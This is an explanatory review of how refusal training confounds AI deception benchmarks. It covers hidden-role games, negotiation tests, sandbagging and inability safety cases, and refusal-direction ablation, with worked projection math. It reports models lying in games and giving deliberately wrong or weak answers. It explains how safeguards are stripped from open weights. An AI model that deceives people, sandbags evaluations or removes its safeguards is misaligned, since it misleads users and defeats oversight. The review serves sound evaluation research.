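# Removing refusals from language models to measure how well they can deceive

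## Why a refusal can look like a lack of skill

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Researchers test whether such models can deceive, meaning whether they can get a person or another model to believe something false. A low score on a deception test can mean that the model is bad at deceiving, or that it can deceive but refused because its developer trained it to turn down requests that look harmful.

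Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can try to tell these explanations apart by altering the model so that it stops refusing, then rerunning the test. They can either train the model briefly or delete an internal signal that accompanies refusal. Evidence on how this affects deception is mostly indirect, since no published study appears to have run the same deception game before and after deleting that signal.

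### Tests that score deception

Many of the tests are hidden-role games. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Among Us as a game in which most players are Crewmates, who do simple tasks around a map, and a minority are Impostors, who try to eliminate the Crewmates without being caught. Players act privately, then meet to discuss their suspicions and vote to eject someone. An Impostor that can't lie convincingly in those meetings is unlikely to last long. Researchers have built similar tests from text versions of Werewolf and Avalon, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) adds a 3D Among Us in which players can also mislead each other without words. The obvious score is the share of games that the deceiving side wins. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) instead has a separate model read transcripts of Mafia games and guess who the mafia are, and counts worse guesses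 as better deception.

Negotiation with private information involves a smaller and more familiar kind of lie. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays both sides, a seller whose true minimum is $1.29 presents $1.95 to the buyer as a "fair price". Whether that counts as lying depends on the definition. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker presents it as concrete fact and it is either made up or contradicts the speaker's own instructions. Inventing a boss who forbids a discount qualifies, as does making a false claim about one's own limits, but a high asking price alone presumably doesn't.

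In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, and several of the tests require the model to manipulate another model. In MakeMeSay, the model must get its partner to say a codeword without the partner working out which word it is. In MakeMePay, it plays a con artist, and its score is the average number of dollars it extracts from a partner holding $100. In False Claim, it writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer, and a second model answers the question after reading it.

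In the con games and hidden-role games, deception is part of the assigned task, so a model that plays honestly isn't doing the task. Whether a model will deceive without being told to is a separate question. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game that contains no instruction to deceive.

### Weights, activations and safety training

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets. They stay the same while the model is in use. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from its weights and the text it is processing, so they differ from one prompt to the next.

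A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one long list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes an update and adds it to the list. This list is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

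The list is a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions, and it can extend more or less far along any direction in that space. Some of those directions correspond to traits that people have names for, such as honesty. Researchers can push the residual stream along one of these directions while the model runs, without changing its weights. This is called activation steering.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and adjusts the model's weights to make the desired outputs more probable. A variant that needs less compute freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

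Most of a model's knowledge comes from the first and longest stage of training, on an enormous body of human writing. That writing is full of bluffs, frauds and unreliable narrators, so a capable model has probably learned something about how lying works. Safety training comes afterwards and is a form of fine-tuning. Developers train the model on examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) explains that refusals arise because developers want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims conflict when a request is malicious, and the usual choice is to give up helpfulness.

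Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline in contexts that resemble the training examples, but it doesn't obviously erase any skill. A request to play a con artist in a harmless game may resemble those examples closely enough that the model refuses.

Some newer training aims to reduce flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which covers a method used in OpenAI's GPT-5, describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for both direct and indirect help. Models trained this way more often redirect the user or answer in part, which makes refusals harder to count.

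### Open refusals and quiet ones

A model can refuse a task by declining openly, or by deflecting, stalling or making only a token effort. When the request is a plain harmful question, most refusals are open. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the replies. Of the replies that didn't comply, 90% were explicit refusals and 10% were implicit. In 39%, the model carried out a safer alternative.

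Only 1% of the refusals were worded as inability. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) treats the distinction between "cannot" and "should not" as basic to all refusals. "Cannot" is the wording most likely to mislead an evaluator, because it makes a trained reluctance look like a missing skill.

Games last many turns and give a model more ways to avoid deceiving. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of lying in a hidden-role game, reports a counterexample to the lying it found elsewhere. When other players asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 about its allegiance, it truthfully replied "I am aligned with the Liars", which gave its secret away. In Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, an informal account of a contest between models at the board game Diplomacy, the Claude models kept cooperating even when survival required deception. A search for refusal phrases would catch neither case. The Diplomacy case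 may not even be a refusal, because a model that hadn't noticed it needed to lie would play the same way.

*Strategic Dishonesty* documents that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong. The equivalent in a deception test would be a lie meant to fail, which would look much like a clumsy lie in a transcript.

The attempt rate therefore depends on how a study classifies replies. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts replies to harmless requests into four grades: helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Counting unhelpful compliance as compliance is sensible for harmless requests, but in a deception game that grade would include a good deal of half-hearted play. Dementaviciute and colleagues detected open refusals through the provider's refusal signal, a list of stock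 phrases, and declines written in prose. They found no consistent way to detect indirect refusals across nine tests, and in the main results they scored them like any other attempt.

### Splitting the score

Some arithmetic helps here. Let *a* be the attempt rate, the share of runs in which the model tries to deceive when the test assigns it to. Let *s* be its success when attempting, the share of those attempts that achieve the test's goal, and let *s0* be the average score it collects in the runs where it refuses. The overall score S averages the two kinds of run, weighted by how often each occurs:

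S = a·s + (1 − a)·s0

Suppose model A attempts 31% of runs and succeeds in 60% of those, while model B attempts every run and succeeds in 30%. If refusals score zero, A scores 0.31 × 0.60 = 0.186 and B scores 0.30. B ranks well above A, although A deceives successfully twice as often when it tries. Real models can show a similar pattern. On False Claim, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the models that declined most often appeared to persuade best in the paragraphs where they did argue as asked.

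Scoring refusals as zero is an assumption, and a bad one for many games. A silent Impostor can survive if the others happen to vote out somebody else. Four Bridges is designed so that a silent player can also do well. Four players choose among four rooms, three with food and one deadly, and only one player knows which room is deadly. A player alone in a food room scores 2, two sharing a room score 1 each, three or more score nothing, and a player in the deadly room loses 1. The informed player can earn the maximum score by keeping quiet, or by honestly naming the deadly room and negotiating to have a food room to itself.

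Suppose refusals earn 0.20 on average. The ranking of the two invented models then flips.

| Model | Attempt rate (a) | Success when attempting (s) | S if s0 = 0 | S if s0 = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.186 | 0.324 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The model that ranks first changes when s0, the score given to a refusal, crosses about 0.165. An evaluator who reports S without s0 therefore leaves out a value that can determine the ranking.

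Silence is also hard to classify, because it may be a refusal or a tactic. Casey and colleagues count it as deception when it leaves the others uninformed, but they note that narrower definitions require a false statement. Reclassifying silent runs does not change S, but it changes all three quantities on the right-hand side.

One response is to drop the refused runs and report *s* alone. Dementaviciute and colleagues did their analysis both ways, reasoning that counting refusals as zero describes the model as deployed, while excluding them describes the model when it complies. But the runs that a model accepts may not be typical. In a biosecurity example, *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, given 200 items to screen, refused 57 of the 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of the 100 benign items. An accuracy figure that excludes refusals would rest on the remaining 106 items, only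 43 of which were stand-ins for toxins.

Model A's 60% is open to the same doubt. It comes from 31% of the runs, and if the other 69% had included attempts too, those might all have failed or all have succeeded, which puts A's score under full effort anywhere between 0.186 and 0.876. My guess would be somewhere near 0.60, but the test hasn't shown it. (To overtake B, A would need to succeed in only about one in six of the runs it used to refuse.)

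When a model refuses to deceive, we can't infer its skill at deception from its general ability. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, finds that Claude models deceive more under inducement than GPT models with similar coding ability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately, because none of them determines the others and harmfulness can be scored only when a model answers.

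### Three readings of a higher score

Suppose an evaluator alters model A to stop it refusing, and its score rises from 0.186 to 0.45, while refusals still score zero. The evaluator then has to work out what the increase means.

The change may have let A use a skill it already had, which is the purpose of the method. A now attempts the task in 75% of runs and still succeeds in 60% of those attempts, so its overall success rate is 45% (0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45).

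The intervention may also have taught the model to deceive better. If A attempts half the runs and succeeds in 90% of those, the score is again 0.45, but A has become much better at deceiving when it tries than it was before. This is a particular concern with further training, because examples of compliance can also show the model how to do the task well. Deleting an internal signal supplies no examples, so teaching is a less plausible explanation there.

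Some other trait might have changed instead. The model might have become less honest in general, less cautious, or just more talkative in meetings. A drop in honesty could produce the same 75% and 60% as a drop in refusals, so the arithmetic can't rule this out. Casey and colleagues show that such a trait can strongly affect play. When they pushed the residual stream of an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, along an honesty direction, deceptive behaviour fell to 0% of runs. An adapter trained for honesty brought it to 6%. Each condition had only 49 runs, but the effect is large, and the game never told the model to deceive, so it had no assigned lie to refuse.

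The honesty result may also explain why some scores don't rise when a model stops refusing. The model may still prefer to tell the truth, and so score badly even if it is skilled at lying.

### Low scores as evidence of safety

A high score on a sound test shows that a model can deceive at least that well. A low score supports a conclusion about ability only if the model was trying, and developers have drawn such conclusions from low scores. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. An inability argument is a safety case based on the claim that the system couldn't do the harm even if nothing stopped it. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), AI developers at that time relied primarily on inability arguments for catastrophic harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the typical form of the argument, that a system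 is safe because it stays below a set of capability thresholds. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the approach to manipulation and states its assumption that the model is performing to the best of its abilities.

If the two invented models took such a test, with refusals scored as zero and a threshold of 0.25, A would pass and B would fail. Yet A is probably more dangerous in the hands of anyone who can remove its refusals, and that could be many people if the developer publishes the weights.

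Refusals are a real protection, and a model that declines to deceive is safe to that extent. But a safety argument that relies on refusals needs evidence of how well they hold up, which a deception score doesn't provide.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends estimating an upper limit on risk by testing models without safety measures that suppress their capabilities. Getting a model to show its best performance is called elicitation, and the paper concedes that nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) separates ordinary failures of elicitation from sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets a stricter standard than DeepMind's. The model must fail the test tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and the developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably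 brings out the ability being tested.

That bar suits a safety case well, because an attacker with the weights could do the same training. It is less suited to measuring what a model can already do. If an evaluator trains a model on deception tasks and it then deceives, the evaluator learns that the model can deceive with training, but can't easily tell how much of the skill it had before.

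## Games in which unmodified models already lie

Several recent studies put unaltered models in games that reward lying. The models deceived in a large share of runs, often without being told to, and some of them still did badly. If trained refusals were the main reason for low deception scores, these models would seldom have lied.

### Lying by default

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts. Each of the 50 scenarios has a client and two bidders, whose private profiles give them a reason to lie. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder, a junior developer, would need 21 days, and the other, a senior developer, would charge at least $6,500. GPT-4o plays the client and picks a winner from the bidders' messages alone. It also acts as an auditor, comparing each message with the sender's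 profile to count false claims. Two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice in 96% of them, and agreed closely with the auditor about which turns were deceptive.

The default instructions told each bidder to highlight its strengths and persuade the client, without mentioning lying. When each bidder sent a single message, all six models still made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so refusals can't have lowered these rates much. GPT-5's rate was 94%. Even if it quietly refused to deceive in all the remaining sessions, removing those refusals could raise *a*, the attempt rate in the earlier formula, only from 0.94 to 1. The *a·s* part of its score would grow by about 6%, unless *s* also changed.

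Some of the false claims may be honest mistakes, since the auditor checks only for a mismatch. But in a smaller follow-up with ten scenarios, Gemini-2.5-Pro stated a decision to deceive in its written reflections in 80% of turns, and Qwen3-Max-Preview did so in 60%.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, found somewhat less lying in a war game about shared resources. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5 mini, build industry and armies, deplete a shared biosphere and can attack their neighbours. On each turn, an agent can announce whom it will attack next, or that it will attack no one. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these announcements with the moves that followed. In runs whose prompts didn't mention permission to lie, 44% of the announcements were false. This figure probably overstates deliberate lying, because it includes cases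 where an agent changed its plan after making an announcement, for example because it saw a neighbour rearm.

Casey and colleagues ran 392 games of Four Bridges, the game with one deadly room and no instruction to deceive. Each of eight recent models was the informed player in 49 runs. Deceptive behaviour ranged from 6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. A model's developer was a poor predictor of how often it deceived, since the GPT models ranged from 6% to 90%. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 mostly proposed the deadly room to another player, while Grok 4.6 mostly kept silent or endorsed a plan that sent someone there.

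A natural explanation is that models refuse less when the task is a game. Casey and colleagues caution that a model may give less weight to the consequences of deceiving when it sees the setting as a game than it would in deployment. By contrast, some models often refused False Claim, which asks for misleading evidence outside any game.

But the word "game" can't fully explain the lying. The bidding prompt never uses it and describes only a bidder trying to win a deal. Raising the stakes inside a game also had little effect on most models. When Casey and colleagues told the informed player that the deadly room would permanently eliminate anyone who entered, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 100% to 76%, and every other model stayed within ten points of its earlier rate. Perhaps models lie more readily when a task looks less like the requests they learned to refuse. An exaggerated sales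 pitch looks like ordinary marketing copy, and a bluff in a strategy game looks like competent play. None of these studies ran the same task with and without the game wording, so this remains a guess.

### What permission to lie changes

Telling a model that it may lie is an easy way to check whether it is reluctant to do so. If training has made it mildly reluctant, it should deceive somewhat more often when one sentence in the prompt permits lying.

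In the second version of the bidding test, the instructions added that a bidder could misrepresent its attributes, costs or capabilities if that helped it win. GPT-5's deception rate rose only from 0.94 to 0.98, but its deception density, which is meant to capture how much of its communication is deceptive, rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Its win rate rose from 0.06 to 0.08. For the other five models, density rose by 0.14 to 0.26 and win rates changed by no more than 0.04 in either direction. Ying and colleagues conclude that the models mistook more fabrication for persuasiveness.

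The numbers support that conclusion less well than they seem to, though it may still be right. The paper defines density as the share of turns that contain a falsehood. In one-message sessions, density should equal the share of sessions with a falsehood, but the reported figures are far apart (0.64 and 0.94 for GPT-5 by default). The density figures must come from a different calculation that the paper doesn't explain. GPT-5's count of false claims per session barely changed, from 3.46 to 3.58.

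The two bidders' win rates also never add up to more than 0.16 in these single-message sessions, which is odd because the client's instructions require it to name one of them. Whatever the reason, it is hard to tell from scores this close to zero whether a change in behaviour helped.

In a longer version, the bidders debate each other and their win rates add up to 1, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. Both bidders received permission to lie at the same time. Ying and colleagues cite Kimi-K2, which won 80% of its debates against Qwen without permission and 66% with it, as evidence that restraint works better. But Qwen's win rate rose from 20% to 34% under the same permission. Letting only one bidder lie would be a fairer test.

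Permission had a clearer effect in the resource game, where false announcements rose from 44% to 65%. The rise is better evidence of deliberate lying than the original 44%, because agents presumably change their plans honestly with or without permission. Most of the rise came from diversions, in which an agent announces one target and attacks another. Diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of announcements, while empty threats rose less.

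Agents also survived more often when they had permission to lie. Survival rose from 26% to 40% in runs without a record of each neighbour's past honesty, and from 32% to 47% in runs with one. Bhandary and colleagues compare whole populations in which every agent had the same permission, so the increase doesn't show that lying helped the liar. They don't report whether an attack was more likely to succeed after a false announcement, which would measure skill at deception.

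### More lies, same results

The bidding study gives better evidence that the amount of lying and its success do not always rise and fall together. After a first session, one of the two bidders analyzed in writing why it had won or lost, then revised its own instructions, with no change to its weights. The table compares the starting results, with and without permission to lie, to the results after this reflection.

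| Model | No permission: density, win rate | Permission: density, win rate | No permission, after reflection: density, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64, 0.06 | 0.78, 0.08 | 0.78, 0.48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.54, 0.04 | 0.72, 0.06 | 0.70, 0.36 |
| Grok-4 | 0.36, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.48, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 0.52, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.12 | 0.68, 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.40, 0.04 | 0.66, 0.04 | 0.60, 0.20 |
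| Kimi-K2 | 0.44, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.56, 0.32 |

Reflection brought each model's density to about the same level as permission did, or slightly lower, but win rates were far higher with reflection. Whatever density measures exactly, it can't account for the difference between win rates of 0.08 and 0.48.

Ying and colleagues attribute the gains to more skilful fabrication. The revising bidder may also have learned to write better pitches, since it had seen its opponent's messages and the client's feedback. In the ten-scenario follow-up, Gemini-2.5-Pro won every session after the researchers steered its reflection towards honesty. (It was hardly honest even then. Its density fell to about 0.40, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session, against roughly 3.7 after unguided reflection. The model was apparently packing more lies into fewer turns, so whether it lied "less"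 depends on the unit.)

In Four Bridges, lying was even less related to results. Deception rates covered nearly the whole possible range, but the informed player ended up alone in a food room, which earns the maximum score, in 91% of all runs, and this rate differed little between honest and deceptive play. At least one other player entered the deadly room in 94% of runs, and still did so in 81% of the runs where the informed player openly named that room. The other players often doubted the warning, and those who voiced doubt entered the room about twice as often as those who didn't.

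In this game, *s* and *s0* from the earlier formula are almost equal, so the overall score stays about the same whatever the attempt rate is. An evaluator can't use that score to measure how well a model deceives or how often it tries, and learns very little if removing refusals doesn't change it.

How much deception helped depended on the other players, and it helped very little against the more suspicious ones. In the honesty-steering experiment by Casey and colleagues, the informed player was Qwen3.6-27B and the others were three copies of Gemma 4 31B. The unaltered Qwen model got a food room to itself in 80% of runs. Under the strongest honesty steering this fell to 27%, apparently because the Gemma players believed its warnings and took the safe rooms first.

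### How well models lie next to people

Win rates are more informative when a game assigns players a deceptive role that they have to keep up throughout. Two studies compare models with human players in such games, though both comparisons are imperfect.

*Hidden in Plain Text* compares 35 games of Mafia played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 played by people. Each GPT-4o game had ten players, two of them mafia. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts, with the roles removed, and named two suspects. It caught at least one mafia member in 52% of the GPT-4o games and 59% of the human games, and caught both in 8% and 13%, respectively. Random guessing would catch at least one in about 38% of the GPT-4o games and 40% of the human games. The study concludes that models deceive better than people.

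The gap is small for so strong a claim. The percentages come from 111 and 87 partial transcripts, because the detector was applied to each game again after every day of play. Even if these transcripts were independent, a six-point difference would be smaller than its standard error. The order reverses on the fourth day, when the detector caught a mafia member in 78% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 62.5% of the human ones, though only nine GPT-4o games and eight human games lasted that long.

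GPT-4o's transcripts were also much longer than the human ones, at roughly 29,500 words per game against 430, with messages averaging 110 words against six. A mafia player may be harder to spot in that much text for reasons unrelated to lying. The detector also measures suspicion from outside the game, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the mafia players fooled the players voting on them.

A low score can result from confusing prompts rather than reluctance to lie or poor lying. During development, a mafia player mistook the night vote on whom to kill for the daytime vote on whom to expel, because the prompts used similar wording for both. The researchers reworded the prompts, but the mistake would otherwise have weakened the model's play.

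*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) measures wins directly in the board game Secret Hitler. In the five-player version, three Liberals don't know anyone else's role, while one Fascist and one player called Hitler know each other's roles. The players elect governments, which choose policies from cards drawn in secret, so a Fascist who passes a fascist policy can blame the draw. The fascist team wins by passing six of its policies, or by getting Hitler elected Chancellor after three have passed.

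Five unmodified open-weight models each played at least 100 games against four algorithmic opponents, which used reputation scores to choose their moves and a language model to write their chat. As Hitler, the models won between 79.5% and 97% of games, compared with 54.5% for experienced human players. As the Fascist, they won between 24.1% and 59.3%, and only R1 Distill 70B beat the human figure of 57.7%.

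Bauer attributes the difference to the roles' demands. Hitler does best by acting like the most agreeable Liberal at the table, which comes easily to a model trained to be helpful, while the Fascist has to actively mislead and manipulate others. So a model can win nearly every game in a nominally deceptive role without showing much skill at deception.

The human figures are only a rough benchmark because they come from about 1,000 games, mostly with seven players, in which people played against each other. Comparing a model's results in its two roles is fairer, since it faced the same kind of bot in both. Gemma 3 12B won 79.5% of its games as Hitler and 24.1% as the Fascist.

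Models in the fascist roles often gave away hidden information, which Bauer attributes to a lack of skill. Neither prompting them to reason before acting nor giving them a memory of their earlier thoughts helped. Some of the leaks could still be unstated refusals to deceive, like Claude Sonnet 3.7's truthful answer about its allegiance in the hidden-role game described earlier. All five models have public weights, so someone could remove their refusals and rerun the games.

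Bauer also proposes a more direct measure of concealment than winning. After each round, the other players privately guess the model's role, and the model gets credit whenever they fail to identify its team. But it also gets full credit when they answer "unknown", so a model that refused to deceive and said nothing might score well.

### Holding back without refusing

A model that never refuses may still deceive less well than it can. It might tell only mild lies, or lies it could easily have made more convincing. A high deception rate doesn't rule this out, and two of the games contain hints of it.

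In the resource game, agents rarely promised peace and then attacked. These betrayals made up between 0.4% and 2% of announcements, and permission to lie hardly changed the rate. The low rate may reflect the model's unwillingness to betray others, but fear of retaliation would produce the same pattern, as Bhandary and colleagues note. Agents that almost always announce attacks also have few chances to betray anyone, so the share of peace promises that agents broke would be more informative.

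Four Bridges offers a stronger hint. In the standard game, only one of the 392 runs was classified as an outright false statement. The deceptive models almost always lured other players or kept quiet. Casey and colleagues then told all four players that one of them knew which room was deadly. The others seemed to press the informed player harder to identify itself, which made silence harder to maintain. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Outright false statements rose to 42 runs, 28 of them by Grok 4.6, and nearly all were denials of having the information.

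Several models seem willing to mislead by omission but not to lie in reply to a direct question. A count of refusals would miss that limit, because the model keeps playing. Honesty may also have been the better strategy once everyone knew that someone was informed. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote in its private notes that it had revealed the room to build trust and secure its own choice, though the game asks for these notes, so they are weak evidence of the model's reasons. Comparing the scores of players who denied and players who disclosed, against the same opponents, would help show whether strategy explains the honesty. If denial earned more and a model still disclosed, reluctance to lie would be the likelier explanation.

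GPT-5's bidding score rose from 0.06 to 0.48 without any change to its weights, so its first score was well below what it could do. It reached 0.46 when it also had permission to lie. Permission therefore didn't help, and GPT-5 was probably not held back by a reluctance that permission could remove. The results are less clear for Qwen3-Max-Preview and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scored 0.56 and 0.46 after reflection with permission, and 0.44 and 0.36 after reflection without it.

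The most direct evidence would come from measuring *s*, the success rate among attempts, before and after removing a model's refusals, against the same opponents in the same scenarios. The model should also play an honest role that needs the same persuasive skill, such as a bidder whose true offer suits the client. If its lies became more convincing but its honest pitches didn't, it had probably been holding back. If both improved, that would suggest the change had made it more persuasive in general. If neither improved, that would count against the idea that it had been holding back, at least in any way that removing refusals can fix.

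## Deleting the refusal direction from thirteen open models

One of the simplest ways to rerun a game without refusals is to delete the model's internal signal that accompanies refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models with public weights, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found in each a direction in the residual stream that largely controlled refusal. Deleting this direction made the model comply with many harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

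Later work has complicated the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. The findings of Arditi and colleagues also may not apply to evaluations of deception, because they derived the direction from harmful requests, and a model's tendency to avoid lying in a game might depend on something else.

### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues gave each model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. They averaged the activations within each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each request, such as its topic, and leaves the consistent differences between the two sets.

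Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token, and they averaged (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a vector of length 1 that points the same way, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

A real model yields many such vectors, because the averages differ between layers and between tokens. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates and kept the one that best stopped refusals when deleted and best caused them when added, while changing other behaviour little. "Refusal direction" is a fair name for what the vector does, since they chose it partly for its effect on refusal, but it is less clear what the vector represents. The two sets of requests differ in how harmful they are as well as in whether the model refuses them, and they acknowledge that the direction could stand for a concept like "harm" or "danger".

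### Deleting it from the activations

The deletion is a projection. It replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, which gives the distance that x extends along r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that distance gives the part of x that lies along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts it. For x = (3, 1), the steps are:

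- r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6
- r̂(r̂ᵀx) = 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08)
- x′ = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The new vector has no component along r̂, because 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.

Later layers can no longer distinguish activations that differed only along r̂. For example, the vector (2.4, 0.2) also becomes (1.44, −1.08). The toy model's harmful and harmless averages both become (0.16, −0.12), so the difference between them is gone. The change is drastic in the toy model because it leaves only one of two dimensions. Gemma-2-9B, which several of the later studies used, has 3,584 numbers per token, so the deletion leaves 3,583 dimensions intact.

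The projection sets the component along r̂ to zero, but harmless requests usually have a nonzero component. In the toy model, their average is 1.4. The projection therefore changes the activations for harmless requests too, which is one way side effects can arise.

Arditi and colleagues applied the projection at every layer and every token, so that no layer could write the direction back in. They added the direction at only one layer, using the full difference between the averages. In the toy model, this addition moves a typical harmless activation from (1, 1) to (4, 5), the position of a typical harmful one.

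### Making the change permanent

The projection can also be built into the weights, because the residual stream is a running sum, and projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting each part before adding them.

Suppose x = (3, 1) is the sum of two contributions, (1, 0) and (2, 1). The projection turns these into (0.64, −0.48) and (0.8, −0.6), which add up to (1.44, −1.08), as before. In a real model, each contribution is the output of a weight matrix W, apart from a constant. Replacing W with W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW stops the matrix from producing any output along r̂. If every matrix that writes to the residual stream is changed this way, the model never represents the direction.

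Arditi and colleagues show that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. The permanent version, often called abliteration, is convenient for evaluators because they can run the altered model in an existing game without adding code to intervene on its activations. But anyone else with the weights can make the same change, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model below $5.

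### What the thirteen models did

The main test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Deleting the direction lowered their refusal rates, and they produced unsafe answers.

Arditi and colleagues scored each reply by searching it for stock refusal phrases and by having another model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether it contained harmful content. The second check matters because a model might drop the stock phrases and still not fulfill the request.

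One of their examples is close to the kind of deception that evaluators test. They asked Llama-3 8B for a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin. The unaltered model declined, but the altered one wrote a fake exposé citing invented sources close to the administration. So deleting the direction can remove a refusal to write falsehoods, at least when the falsehood is also obviously harmful. A single example doesn't show how often this happens or whether the article would fool anyone.

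In the reverse test, the researchers added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. The deletion test suggests that refusal depends on the direction, and this test shows that the direction is also enough to produce refusal.

Results on a second benchmark, HarmBench, were more mixed. Arditi and colleagues used a set of 159 harmful requests from it, and used its own classifier to label whether a model carried them out. They ran the benchmark with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The table shows how often the altered models complied.

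| Altered model | With default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Qwen models complied about equally often with or without a system prompt, but Llama-2 70B still complied with fewer than 5% of the requests when given its system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the gap, and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

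A hidden-role game usually has its own long system prompt, so a model that no longer refuses a list of harmful requests may still refuse in the game. Evaluators have to measure the attempt rate in the game itself, using the game's prompt.

### One direction across languages, several across reasons

The strongest support for a shared direction comes from tests on translated requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. They derived a refusal direction from only the English requests, deleted it, and tested models on 572 harmful requests per language. Compliance rose substantially in every language. Deleting directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, and raised compliance to close to or above 90% in languages where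 the model had refused reliably.

The direction therefore isn't specific to English phrases like "I'm sorry, but I can't", but it is still a direction for one kind of request, since each translated set asked for the same harmful things. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the reason for refusing, using 11 sets of requests and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some sets were ordinary safety cases, such as requests for help with crimes or hate speech. Others contained requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person.

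Each set gave a different direction. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between sets were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions from different samples of the same kind of request nearly always had cosines above 0.95, so the differences between sets weren't just noise from small samples.

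Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. In Gemma, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both harmful and benign requests. The wording of the refusals, however, depended on the direction. When Joad and colleagues added the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations, even though the requests were harmful ones that it would normally refuse on other grounds. Adding a single direction can evidently make a model say "I'm not able to", so a refusal in those words is poor evidence about the model's ability.

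Joad and colleagues report that deleting the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but that the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests. They conclude that those refusals use components that the safety direction doesn't capture.

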